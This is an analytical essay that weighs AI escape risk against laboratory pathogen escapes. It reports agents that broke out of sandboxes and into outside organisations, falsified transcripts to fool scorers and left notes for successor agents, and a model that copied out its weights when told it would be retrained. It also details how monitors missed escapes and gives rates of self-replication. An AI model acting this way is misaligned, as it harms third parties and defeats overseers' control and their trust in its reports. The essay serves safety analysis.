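The people who guard an AI are part of its containment, and an AI can look for weaknesses in them too. As Yudkowsky put it in 2002, "Humans are not secure." He devised the AI-box role-plays to answer people who said they couldn't imagine any argument that would make them open the box. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he argued that searching for such an argument and not finding one doesn't prove that none exists.

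The rules help both sides. The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours and may not consult anyone, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The player acting as the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and must persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly, so a release obtained by a trick doesn't count. A real AI could use tricks, and a real gatekeeper could end the conversation, think it over and ask a colleague.

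Yudkowsky's first two wins, in 2002, were against people who were sure they would not let the AI out, for stakes of $10 and $20. Both of his losses came later, after others had begun offering thousands of dollars. In total, he won three of five games. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

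Secrecy makes them even harder to interpret. Neither player may reveal what was said, so that nobody can read the winning argument and decide it wouldn't have worked on them. That concern is fair, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work on a trained guard.

Later players had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a win for the AI, and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* reports a win for the gatekeeper, who found the game uninteresting. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage describes winning once in each role but thinks gatekeepers should normally win. The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage seems to have changed their mind afterwards about letting the AI out, which would have been too late with a real AI.

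We now have much better evidence on AI persuasion, though none of it comes from guards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses, but the AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

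The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. If this carries over to keepers, limiting how much a confined AI may write would be an easy precaution. But changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than persuading a keeper to break the one rule of the job, and these participants had no reason to resist.

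The closest experiment to the keeper's situation is in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In it, 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, which in some cases had a hidden goal. In one, the person was setting up a website, and the AI's goal was to get access to all the files in their personal folder. Across all four decisions, people made the choice that served the AI's goal 65.4% of the time. Some might have made that choice anyway, so the AI probably influenced fewer decisions than that.

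The rate dropped to 30.4% when a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the person, even though this monitor was a weaker model than the one it was watching. The monitor also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points.

The file scenario seems a more realistic threat than the role-plays. Staff at an AI company will rarely face a request to let the AI out, and most would refuse it. But they decide many times a day whether an agent may open a folder, install a program or use a login. An agent that needs one more permission to finish its task can give a sensible reason for asking, and the person who grants it may never realise they have given the agent a way out.

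Familiarity might make keepers harder to fool. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI models beat paid human persuaders, but people went along with the AI less often over repeated exchanges once they had seen it was unreliable. A keeper who works with the same model for months may learn when to doubt it, but could also stop doubting a model that is nearly always right. But the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins got out through software flaws and open connections, without having to persuade anyone.

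### Germs that adapt and doors left open

One objection to the comparison is that pathogens also adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and a virus can become more transmissible as it spreads through a population. In a sense, evolution produces far more variations than any AI agent could try.

But selection works only through survivors that reproduce. A microbe that dies halfway through a filter passes nothing on, so there is no equivalent of passing the first barrier and then working on the second. Being closer to the door also doesn't help a bacterium in a sealed flask produce more offspring. Selection can favour traits that make an escape worse, especially when researchers breed a virus to spread more easily, and it can weaken the effect of a barrier such as a disinfectant that kills most microbes but not all. The historical rates already include whatever adaptation of this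 kind took place in the laboratories they cover, but nothing like an agent that reads about its own test and plans around it.

The other, stronger objection is that an AI with no reason to leave may ignore an opening. A gas leaks through any hole it reaches, and a microbe on a torn glove will infect the worker if the conditions are right, but an agent that is making progress on its task may never test the network connection. In Anthropic's programming jobs, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, even though it could not finish the jobs without leaving. If most agents behaved like that, a rate based on how often people leave openings would overstate the number of escapes.

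We don't know how far we can rely on this restraint. The internal research model that attacked a real company stopped when it realised the company was real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off in only about one replay in twenty. A single run in which an agent doesn't use a way out is therefore weak evidence that it won't use one next time.

A model's inclination to escape can also change quickly in either direction. Anthropic's newest models tried to escape much less often than Mythos 5, and the company doesn't fully know why. That restraint comes from training, which is repeated for each new model, while the ability to find exits has grown with almost every release. Developers could make escape attempts less likely by checking that tasks have solutions, giving agents a working way to quit and stating plainly which systems are off limits. Those measures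 would have helped with several of the 2026 incidents, but they would do little to stop a model that had its own reasons to leave.

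## Is an AI easier to watch than a germ?

People can watch an AI far more closely than a germ, which is one of the main reasons to think historical rates overstate the risk. Nobody sees a bacterium pass through a torn glove. The worker may feel well for days or never fall ill, and investigators have to work out what probably happened from memories and blood tests. They often can't. Canadian laboratories, for example, failed to establish how nearly a third of their infected people had caught the infection.

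An AI agent acts by issuing commands, and its developer can save every command, its result and the reasoning the model wrote before choosing it. Staff can search that record months later, or rerun the model from any point in it to see what it does. If this lets them catch most escapes early, the chance that an escape is not stopped, which is the last factor in the escape formula, should be much lower for AI than for pathogens.

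### The white-box argument

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* makes a strong version of this case and puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. It calls an AI a "white box" and a human brain a "black box", because developers can read and change every number inside a model. They also control everything the model sees and can reset its memory after each experiment, so they can repeat the experiment exactly and the AI can't adapt to it.

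Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, quotes that passage in a sceptical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He agrees that developers can see everything inside a language model but doubts that they understand what they see. Explaining why a model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" might take decades, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tended to pitch left in thin air could probably explain why quite soon.

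*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* makes a similar objection, that having a model's weights is very different from knowing what goes on in them. Pope answered that this missed the point because the white-box argument is about optimisation. Developers can calculate how to adjust the weights to make a behaviour less likely without understanding the model.

This answer supports only a limited conclusion about watching, because developers can deliberately correct only behaviour they have noticed. Anthropic now blames the Mythos 5 break-in partly on "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company had not closely tracked this habit before it investigated the incident, although the habit had already been fading in newer models, apparently as a side effect of other changes to training.

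Byrnes also doubts that resets will always work. A future AI might keep learning, as people do, so the results of an experiment on it would be open to question once it had read something new, such as that day's newspaper. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose replied that developers could let the AI learn during the experiments too. Another commenter pointed out that reading a newspaper leaves most of a person's habits unchanged. Byrnes thought years of learning on the job would be a fairer comparison.

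Byrnes accepts that the language models of the time did not learn this way. But something similar has already happened with groups of agents. According to METR, when an OpenAI agent's sandbox reset itself in July 2026, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, but the messages it had left for other agents remained.

Replaying has still been useful. Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during its break-in and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. Without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model had been able to interpret the evidence but had explained it away. A laboratory can't replay an accidental infection with one detail changed.

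The attack on Hugging Face is harder to replay. METR couldn't question the model that did most of it, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident. Even if METR had been given access, restarting one agent would not have brought back the hundreds of others whose messages it was reading.

### Recorded, read and acted on

A saved record helps only if a person or program reads it in time and someone then acts on it. Laboratories usually lack such a record. In the AI incidents of 2026, the companies nearly always had one, but they read it late or did too little about what they found.

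| What happened | Who noticed first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet from OpenAI's sandboxes (by 26 May) | A team at OpenAI, at about the time | The activity continued |
| Agents probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's security tool, on 27 June | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| Agents took over OpenAI's package service (26 June) | OpenAI staff dealing with an outage, on 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline and resumed tests on 7 July |
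| Agents broke into Hugging Face (11–13 July) | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July | OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations (from April) | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic had stopped its cyber tests on 23 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine (January) | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic widened its search |

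Anthropic's July review is the best evidence that an AI is easier to watch than a germ. The company searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day of starting. No biology laboratory could review that much past work so quickly. But the earliest of the three dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Another incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months, partly because an AI agent carried out the first search and missed it.

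Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling, though good for measuring common behaviour, is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers had picked 10% of the 141,006 runs at random (Anthropic doesn't give the real share), they would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs with a break-in.

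At OpenAI, people read the warnings and let the test continue. The alert of 27 June led responders to the right cyber test, and according to OpenAI's report, they worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They may have done so because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI responded after the outage in July, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not yet understood that the agents were working together.

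Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's alert of 19 July was about the agents' later activity inside its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI might have taken longer to link its agents to the break-in if they had not also been active inside its own systems.

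Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. A germ can be easier to spot, because an outbreak makes people ill and some of them see a doctor, while a break-in that only copies data may have no visible effect. Outside defences helped in one case, when the public software registry's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package in under an hour, though 15 systems had already run it.

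Investigators know how the AI agents got out in each of these incidents, but they can't always tell how a laboratory worker was infected. This difference is partly a selection effect, because an AI escape that left no trace would not be counted, while a worker who falls ill is counted even if no exposure is known.

### The trouble with reading everything

These records are far too long for people to read. At ten minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's wider search flagged would take one person about 770 years of full-time work, and many would take much longer to read.

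AI can read the transcripts, but close reading is expensive. METR used about $400,000 in AI credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would cost about $43 million to study. This is an upper estimate, because METR's transcripts were unusually long and a routine check could be much less thorough.

METR's AI readers also made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The readers also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that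 its readers had misled it on purpose, since they ran on one of the two models that took part in the attack.

False alarms also make AIs harder to watch, especially in the tests where escapes are most likely. A monitor that looks for hacking will go off constantly during a hacking exercise, which is why Anthropic didn't use its ordinary filters there. A much better monitor might flag every run with a break-in and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. Over 141,006 runs, it would still raise about 1,410 false alarms and only six real ones, so 99.6% of its alarms would be false.

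Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. The decision at OpenAI on 27 June may have been a similar error, although the responders there had investigated and knew roughly what the agents were doing.

OpenAI already had programs that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mostly used them on agents that write code for its own staff. They weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

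### How well monitors work

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. The monitors block the action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. Neither company has published a miss rate.

Both results are encouraging, but each company tested its monitor on incidents it already knew about, which had prompted it to improve its monitoring, so passing is the least we should expect. We would learn more from testing a monitor on an escape its designers had not seen. Anthropic came close to this by also trying two filters it had not built for this kind of failure. The table below also includes a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, which Anthropic designed mainly to catch sabotage but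 also recklessness like this.

| Share that each monitor would have flagged | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking, shown only the model's actions | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Filter against dangerous actions by coding agents | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| After-the-fact monitor for sabotage and recklessness | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions | Only passages where the model described the harm |

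The hacking filter would have stopped all three, because a single flagged turn ends the session and the filter flagged many turns before the models reached the internet. But it would also end nearly every legitimate hacking test.

The filter for coding agents blocks an action but lets the agent continue. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The filter did badly on the research model, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the filter was instructed to allow.

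The 1% in the bottom row is the most worrying figure. The after-the-fact monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Reasoning is still useful to monitors. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model noticed the damage it had done and wrote about it. When given the actions alone, the monitor flagged nothing. A developer could run two copies of the monitor, one with the reasoning and one without. On these results, the pair would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms to check.

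### An AI can change the record

An AI writes much of its own record, whereas a germ has no influence over a laboratory's notes on it. Mythos 5 may have misled the monitor unintentionally, but the monitor would have missed the break-in either way.

Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately falsified records. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. Every case it found was a small trial and easy to spot. The false entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about fooling people. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering of some kind.

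The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because METR later found some falsified entries that its search had missed. Skilful falsification would also be harder to find than clumsy attempts. But if agents had been hiding something serious, METR would have expected to see some intermediate cases, and it saw none.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the system saved it, while METR also counted entries that were false from the start. Both statements could then be true, but a monitor reading those entries would still get a false account.

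The transcripts had gaps as well. METR estimates that it received records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board. Resets had wiped some of the rest. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the board's messages, but can't rule it out. By 19 July some agents had administrator access to the machines that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board for METR the next day.

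Developers can protect themselves by keeping other records that don't pass through the agent. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from ordinary security tools that monitor the network and account use, so a false entry in a transcript would not have prevented either alert.

The agents' reasoning was much more honest than their transcripts. According to OpenAI, the models were highly explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer. METR was surprised that the agents made no effort to disguise their reasoning after working so hard to disguise their actions. It suggests that one cause may be that OpenAI tries not to train on a model's reasoning, since a model that has never been rewarded or penalized for its reasoning has little reason to hide it.

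A model's written reasoning can reveal what it is thinking, while an infected worker's body offers no such record, and this is a real advantage for AI containment. The advantage is also easy to lose. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning in some training runs, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking. What a model discloses can also depend on who it expects to read it. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

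### What faster detection is worth

A rough calculation shows how much these delays matter. Suppose there are 100 escapes, each of which does serious harm after three days. OpenAI's agents took about that long to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's servers. Staff eventually catch a share *d* of the escapes, after an average delay of *m* days. If an escape that they are going to catch is equally likely to come to light on any day that it is still running, the number that they fail to stop in time is:

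*100 × [1 − d × (1 − e^(−3/m))]*

| Average delay | Staff eventually catch 50% | Staff eventually catch 90% | Staff eventually catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 day | 52 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 days | 68 | 43 | 37 |
| 12 days | 89 | 80 | 78 |
| 90 days | 98 | 97 | 97 |

With a delay of an hour, raising the share of escapes a monitor catches from 90% to 99% cuts the number of harmful escapes from ten to one. At twelve days, about the time between OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in July and the company tracing the attack to them, the same improvement prevents only two harmful escapes. At 90 days, close to the delay in Anthropic's April incident, it prevents almost none. A monitor that catches half of all escapes within an hour prevents more harm than one that catches nearly all of them after twelve days.

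The share of escapes caught also depends on how staff respond to alarms. If the logs capture 99% of escapes, a monitor flags 95% of those, and staff respond to half of the alarms, they catch only 47% of escapes. Better logging could hardly improve that figure, but requiring staff to stop the run unless they can explain the alarm might nearly double it.

Whether an AI is easier to watch than a germ therefore depends a good deal on the developer. A developer with live monitors that block actions could be near the top of the table, where the historical rates would greatly overstate the risk. One that samples transcripts weeks later is near the bottom. It will learn far more from an escape than a laboratory learns from an unexplained infection, but will seldom prevent the harm.

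This assumes that the model is still running on its developer's machines. As far as anyone has disclosed, that was true throughout the 2026 incidents, so the developers had a record of the break-ins even where the victims had noticed nothing. A copy of the weights running on someone else's computer would send its developer no logs, so it would be about as hard to track as an infection in a worker who has gone home feeling well.

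## Is an escaped AI easier to stop than an escaped germ?

Catching an escape early only helps if someone can then stop it. An AI is clearly vulnerable here because it runs on computers whose owners can turn them off. Two sceptics argued along these lines when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected the ways people could pull the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who saw the problem as ordinary engineering and wrote that people will reprogram an AI if they dislike what it decides.

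Doctors can't switch off a virus in someone's lungs or restore it to an earlier version, as operators might with an AI. If past escapes did their damage because nobody could recall the germ, the historical record overstates the risk from an AI that can be switched off. However, people did stop some of the worst laboratory escapes, and an AI's off switch only helps if someone can reach it.

### How three outbreaks ended

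The 1977 influenza is the clearest case of an escape that nobody stopped. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. It may have come from a laboratory accident or from a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough, and researchers still dispute which. Laboratories in the region said at the time that they had not been working with such a strain. Manheim and Lewis estimate that the virus infected millions of people, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

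The Birmingham smallpox outbreak of 1978, by contrast, stopped after two cases. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the city's medical school. She had been ill for about two weeks before doctors recognised the disease, and she later died. Health officials vaccinated and quarantined hundreds of people who might have met her. Only her mother caught smallpox, and she survived.

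In 2004, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS. Manheim and Lewis found sources that report either six or 11 further cases in the community, and one researcher's mother died. There was no vaccine, so the authorities relied on isolating patients, quarantining their contacts and closing the institute.

Isolation worked in Birmingham and Beijing largely because people with smallpox or SARS pass on little virus until they are visibly ill. Officials could therefore find the sick and their contacts before the disease spread much further. People with influenza can infect others before they feel unwell, and many never feel ill enough to see a doctor. By the time anyone identified the 1977 strain, there were far too many contacts to trace.

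An escaped germ can be stopped if it spreads slowly and is detected early, as smallpox can be. The argument that an AI can be switched off therefore overstates how much easier it would be to stop than smallpox. An AI could still be much easier to stop than influenza, which spreads before anyone notices, but that depends on whether the AI does the same.

### Whose computers is it running on?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running on OpenAI's computers, and the attack shows how well switching agents off can work. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once. METR suspects that an unidentified outside process killed them. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until eight days later. The 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning, and activity fell sharply, though this may be partly because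 the agents had failed to find what they were looking for. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The deliberate shutdown was slower. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, teams had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights away. It then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown took ten days from the first alert, even though OpenAI was working on its own systems and had mobilised the whole company.

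Turning off the agents also doesn't undo what they have done elsewhere. They had put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked every five seconds for new commands. Without agents to write commands, such a program has nothing to run, but a stolen password keeps working until its owner changes it. Restoring a server from a backup can bring back deleted files, but it doesn't remove copies of private data stored elsewhere.

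METR had assessed this kind of shutdown a few months earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), those agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have made one that would survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. OpenAI's experience in July is consistent with that. But METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

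All this changes if a copy of the weights is running somewhere else.

| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | The developer | Staff may miss a running version |
| A rented cloud computer | The cloud company | The company may not know which customer is responsible |
| A stranger's hacked server | The server's owner | The owner may not know it is there |
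| Many such places at once | Each owner separately | One copy that nobody finds can make more |

Clegg's power station is a good answer to the case in the first row. In the last row, the equivalent would be turning off a large part of the world's computers. One reader of *Superintelligence 13* imagined doing this with a global blackout lasting days, and guessed that millions would die. A government might refuse to do that even if the AI was doing serious harm.

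### Can models keep copies of themselves running?

A virus gets everything it needs from the person it infects, while a copy of an AI model needs powerful chips, electricity and a network connection. Somebody has to pay for these or fail to notice that they are in use.

*RepliBench*, AISI's set of tests for this ability, divides the job into four parts: getting resources such as computing power, copying the weights out, setting them up on new machines and keeping them running. The first models tested could rent cloud computers and get weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI reports that in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This is a low standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent tries would meet it.

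Scores have risen quickly since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes improvement in several of these skills, though only in controlled and simplified environments. The average score rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to a later paper from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence at once. The researchers told models to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a question. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead.

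| Model doing the work | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
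| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Air and colleagues report the first set of percentages, which is the right one for measuring ability. The second is closer to what would happen if somebody gave these models the same instructions. Neither shows what a model would do without such instructions. Opus 4.5 broke into the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but it produced a working copy in only six. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome the difficulty with copying.

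The copies could also make copies. After one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A success rate can't be estimated from this single demonstration. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 78% of runs at the third step. If the steps are independent, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, again excluding refusals.

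Like an epidemic, such a chain would grow only if each case produced more than one new case on average. For a model, that average is the number of suitable servers a copy reaches before someone removes it, multiplied by its chance of success on each. In a version of the test where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need to reach 16 suitable servers to leave one successor on average. If real defences cut the success rate to one in a thousand, it would need to reach a thousand.

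Real servers would be much harder targets. Each server in the experiment had one simple flaw, no defences and a password stored where an intruder could find it, and the prompt specified which server to attack. The larger Qwen model also needs about 119 gigabytes of storage and two high-end AI chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to models spreading in the wild, but they didn't test this. A model could avoid the search by renting chips, at about $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models and $5 to $8 for the larger one, or between $9,000 and $70,000 a year for each copy. It would then need a source of money and a way past the identity checks.

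On the other hand, each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. People infected with smallpox don't become ill for well over a week, which gave the officials in Birmingham time to find them before they became infectious. Human investigators couldn't keep up with an AI that copies itself that quickly, although an automatic system that blocks suspicious transfers might. The models in the table are also older than those that attacked Hugging Face, so today's models would probably do better.

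The largest gap in this evidence is that no public experiment has tested a full escape by one of the most capable models. Qwen's developer already can't recall it, because anyone can download it. To get beyond its developer's control, a model like Claude or GPT would first have to get its weights out of a company that guards them, and then find enough hardware to run a system that may be much larger than Qwen.

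A model would also have to try to escape, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025. But the prospect of Kelly's remedy might give a model a reason to try. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The researchers set up both the threat and the opportunity, so these percentages don't measure how often a model would do this in practice. The results do suggest that a developer should secure the weights before telling a model about plans to change it.

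### What survived the restart at OpenAI

Restarting seems safer than switching off, because it removes whatever an agent has changed and lets useful work continue. OpenAI tried this before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It took the compromised package service offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt one online early the next day, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. Three attempts that day to reach outside addresses through the new service failed.

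Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, only about three hours after the earliest runs that METR examined had started.

The agents that set up the new message board may have carried the habit over from training, since they were trained while the old board existed and agents could reach the internet through the package service. Deleting the old messages did not change the model's weights, which training had adjusted according to what earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, became more common as training went on. To undo a habit learned this way, a developer has to restore weights saved before that training or train the model again, because restarting the sandbox leaves the weights unchanged.

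OpenAI thinks the training probably made a message board a more obvious idea, but it is hard to know how much this mattered. As far as anyone knows, the first agent to leave a note in May had no earlier board to learn from, so the July agents might have thought of it anyway.

Shared storage caused a clearer failure on 19 July. Agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, including what they needed to make themselves administrators again. They could use the method without discovering it themselves, even if the earlier agents were no longer running. To be sure of a clean start, OpenAI would have had to erase or replace everything the earlier agents could have written to, including keys and passwords.

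Agents can also leave work to their successors on purpose. METR describes how the agent that started the main July message board met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newer one then coordinated hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after the handover would have achieved little.

Some agents even tried to trigger a reset of their sandboxes to hide cheating, because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. A reset would also have deleted recent activity from those transcripts. METR found no sign that any of these attempts had succeeded by 13 July. Developers should therefore copy a system's records before restarting it, as OpenAI did with the old package service's storage.

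OpenAI itself brought back one cause of the trouble when it restarted its hacking test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the July message board. The new agents got the same tasks, and so had the same reason to look for a way to cheat.

### Each restart is another try

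The chance of at least one more escape grows with every restart, as it does with repeated tries at a barrier. Repairs should lower the risk each time, but by how much depends on what staff repair. A clean copy of software still contains every flaw that nobody has found. If staff fix only the flaw that the last escape revealed, they can expect roughly one escape for each separate flaw that agents can find. OpenAI's agents used at least three flaws in the package service between May and July.

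Germs can also escape again when a laboratory reopens after an accident. Manheim and Lewis list six events between 1978 and 2004 in which cattle caught foot-and-mouth disease at the US government's Plum Island laboratory. Escaping in 1978 did not make the virus any better at escaping in 2004, but an AI might get better at it if its developer trains it on what happened or leaves the AI's notes in place.

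Developers also have strong reasons to restart quickly. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It described the cost and delay as significant. A company is unlikely to accept such disruption after every alarm, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop even one test. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This policy makes stopping the default, but it doesn't determine when it is safe to restart.

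Removing the thing that keeps failing is more reliable than repairing it. After the Birmingham case, most laboratories that held smallpox destroyed their stocks or gave them up, and since the 1980s only two have officially kept the virus. After 20 July, OpenAI did something similar on a much smaller scale by removing the package service from its research sandboxes. Agents could then no longer get out through any flaw in the service, including flaws they had not yet found.

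## In which direction, and how far, should the historical rates be adjusted?

An AI's ability to search for ways out raises the rate of escape, while logs, monitors and off switches lower it. To judge which effect is larger, we need the historical and AI rates in the same units, but the two best-documented records are in different units. Canadian laboratories had about one exposure incident per 15 licence-years in 2024, while Claude models broke into outside systems about twice per 100,000 runs.

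### Licences, runs and years

Those figures cover different amounts of work, since a laboratory licence covers a year of work by everyone in a laboratory and an AI run covers one attempt at one task. The incident rate per run is about 1/3,200 of the rate per licence. Per year, however, the AI rate is higher. Anthropic's four incidents happened between January and July 2026, which is about seven a year, or roughly a hundred times the rate for a Canadian licence.

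We could also divide the laboratory's year into single operations, such as opening a culture plate. Nobody counts these, so in the bottom row of the table we assume 40,000 a year per licence.

| What we compare | Laboratories | Anthropic | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licence-year with one run | 1 in 15 | 1 in 47,000 | AI, by about 3,200 times |
| One licence-year with one company-year | 0.07 | 7 | Laboratories, by about 100 times |
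| One operation with one run | 1.7 per million | 21 per million | Laboratories, by about 13 times |

The two rates in the bottom row would be equal if a licence covered about 3,200 operations a year, or nine a day. A hospital laboratory that handles hundreds of samples a day is probably safer per sample than Claude was per run, but a small company that opens its freezer once a week probably isn't.

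Even with the right number of operations, the two rates would count different kinds of events. Most Canadian exposure incidents made nobody ill, whereas all four of Anthropic's incidents reached a third party's system. If we count confirmed infections instead of exposures, the gap between the yearly rates grows from about 100 times to more than 4,000 times. The closest AI equivalent of a harmless exposure is an open connection that leads to no break-in, and Anthropic has said only that it found several of these.

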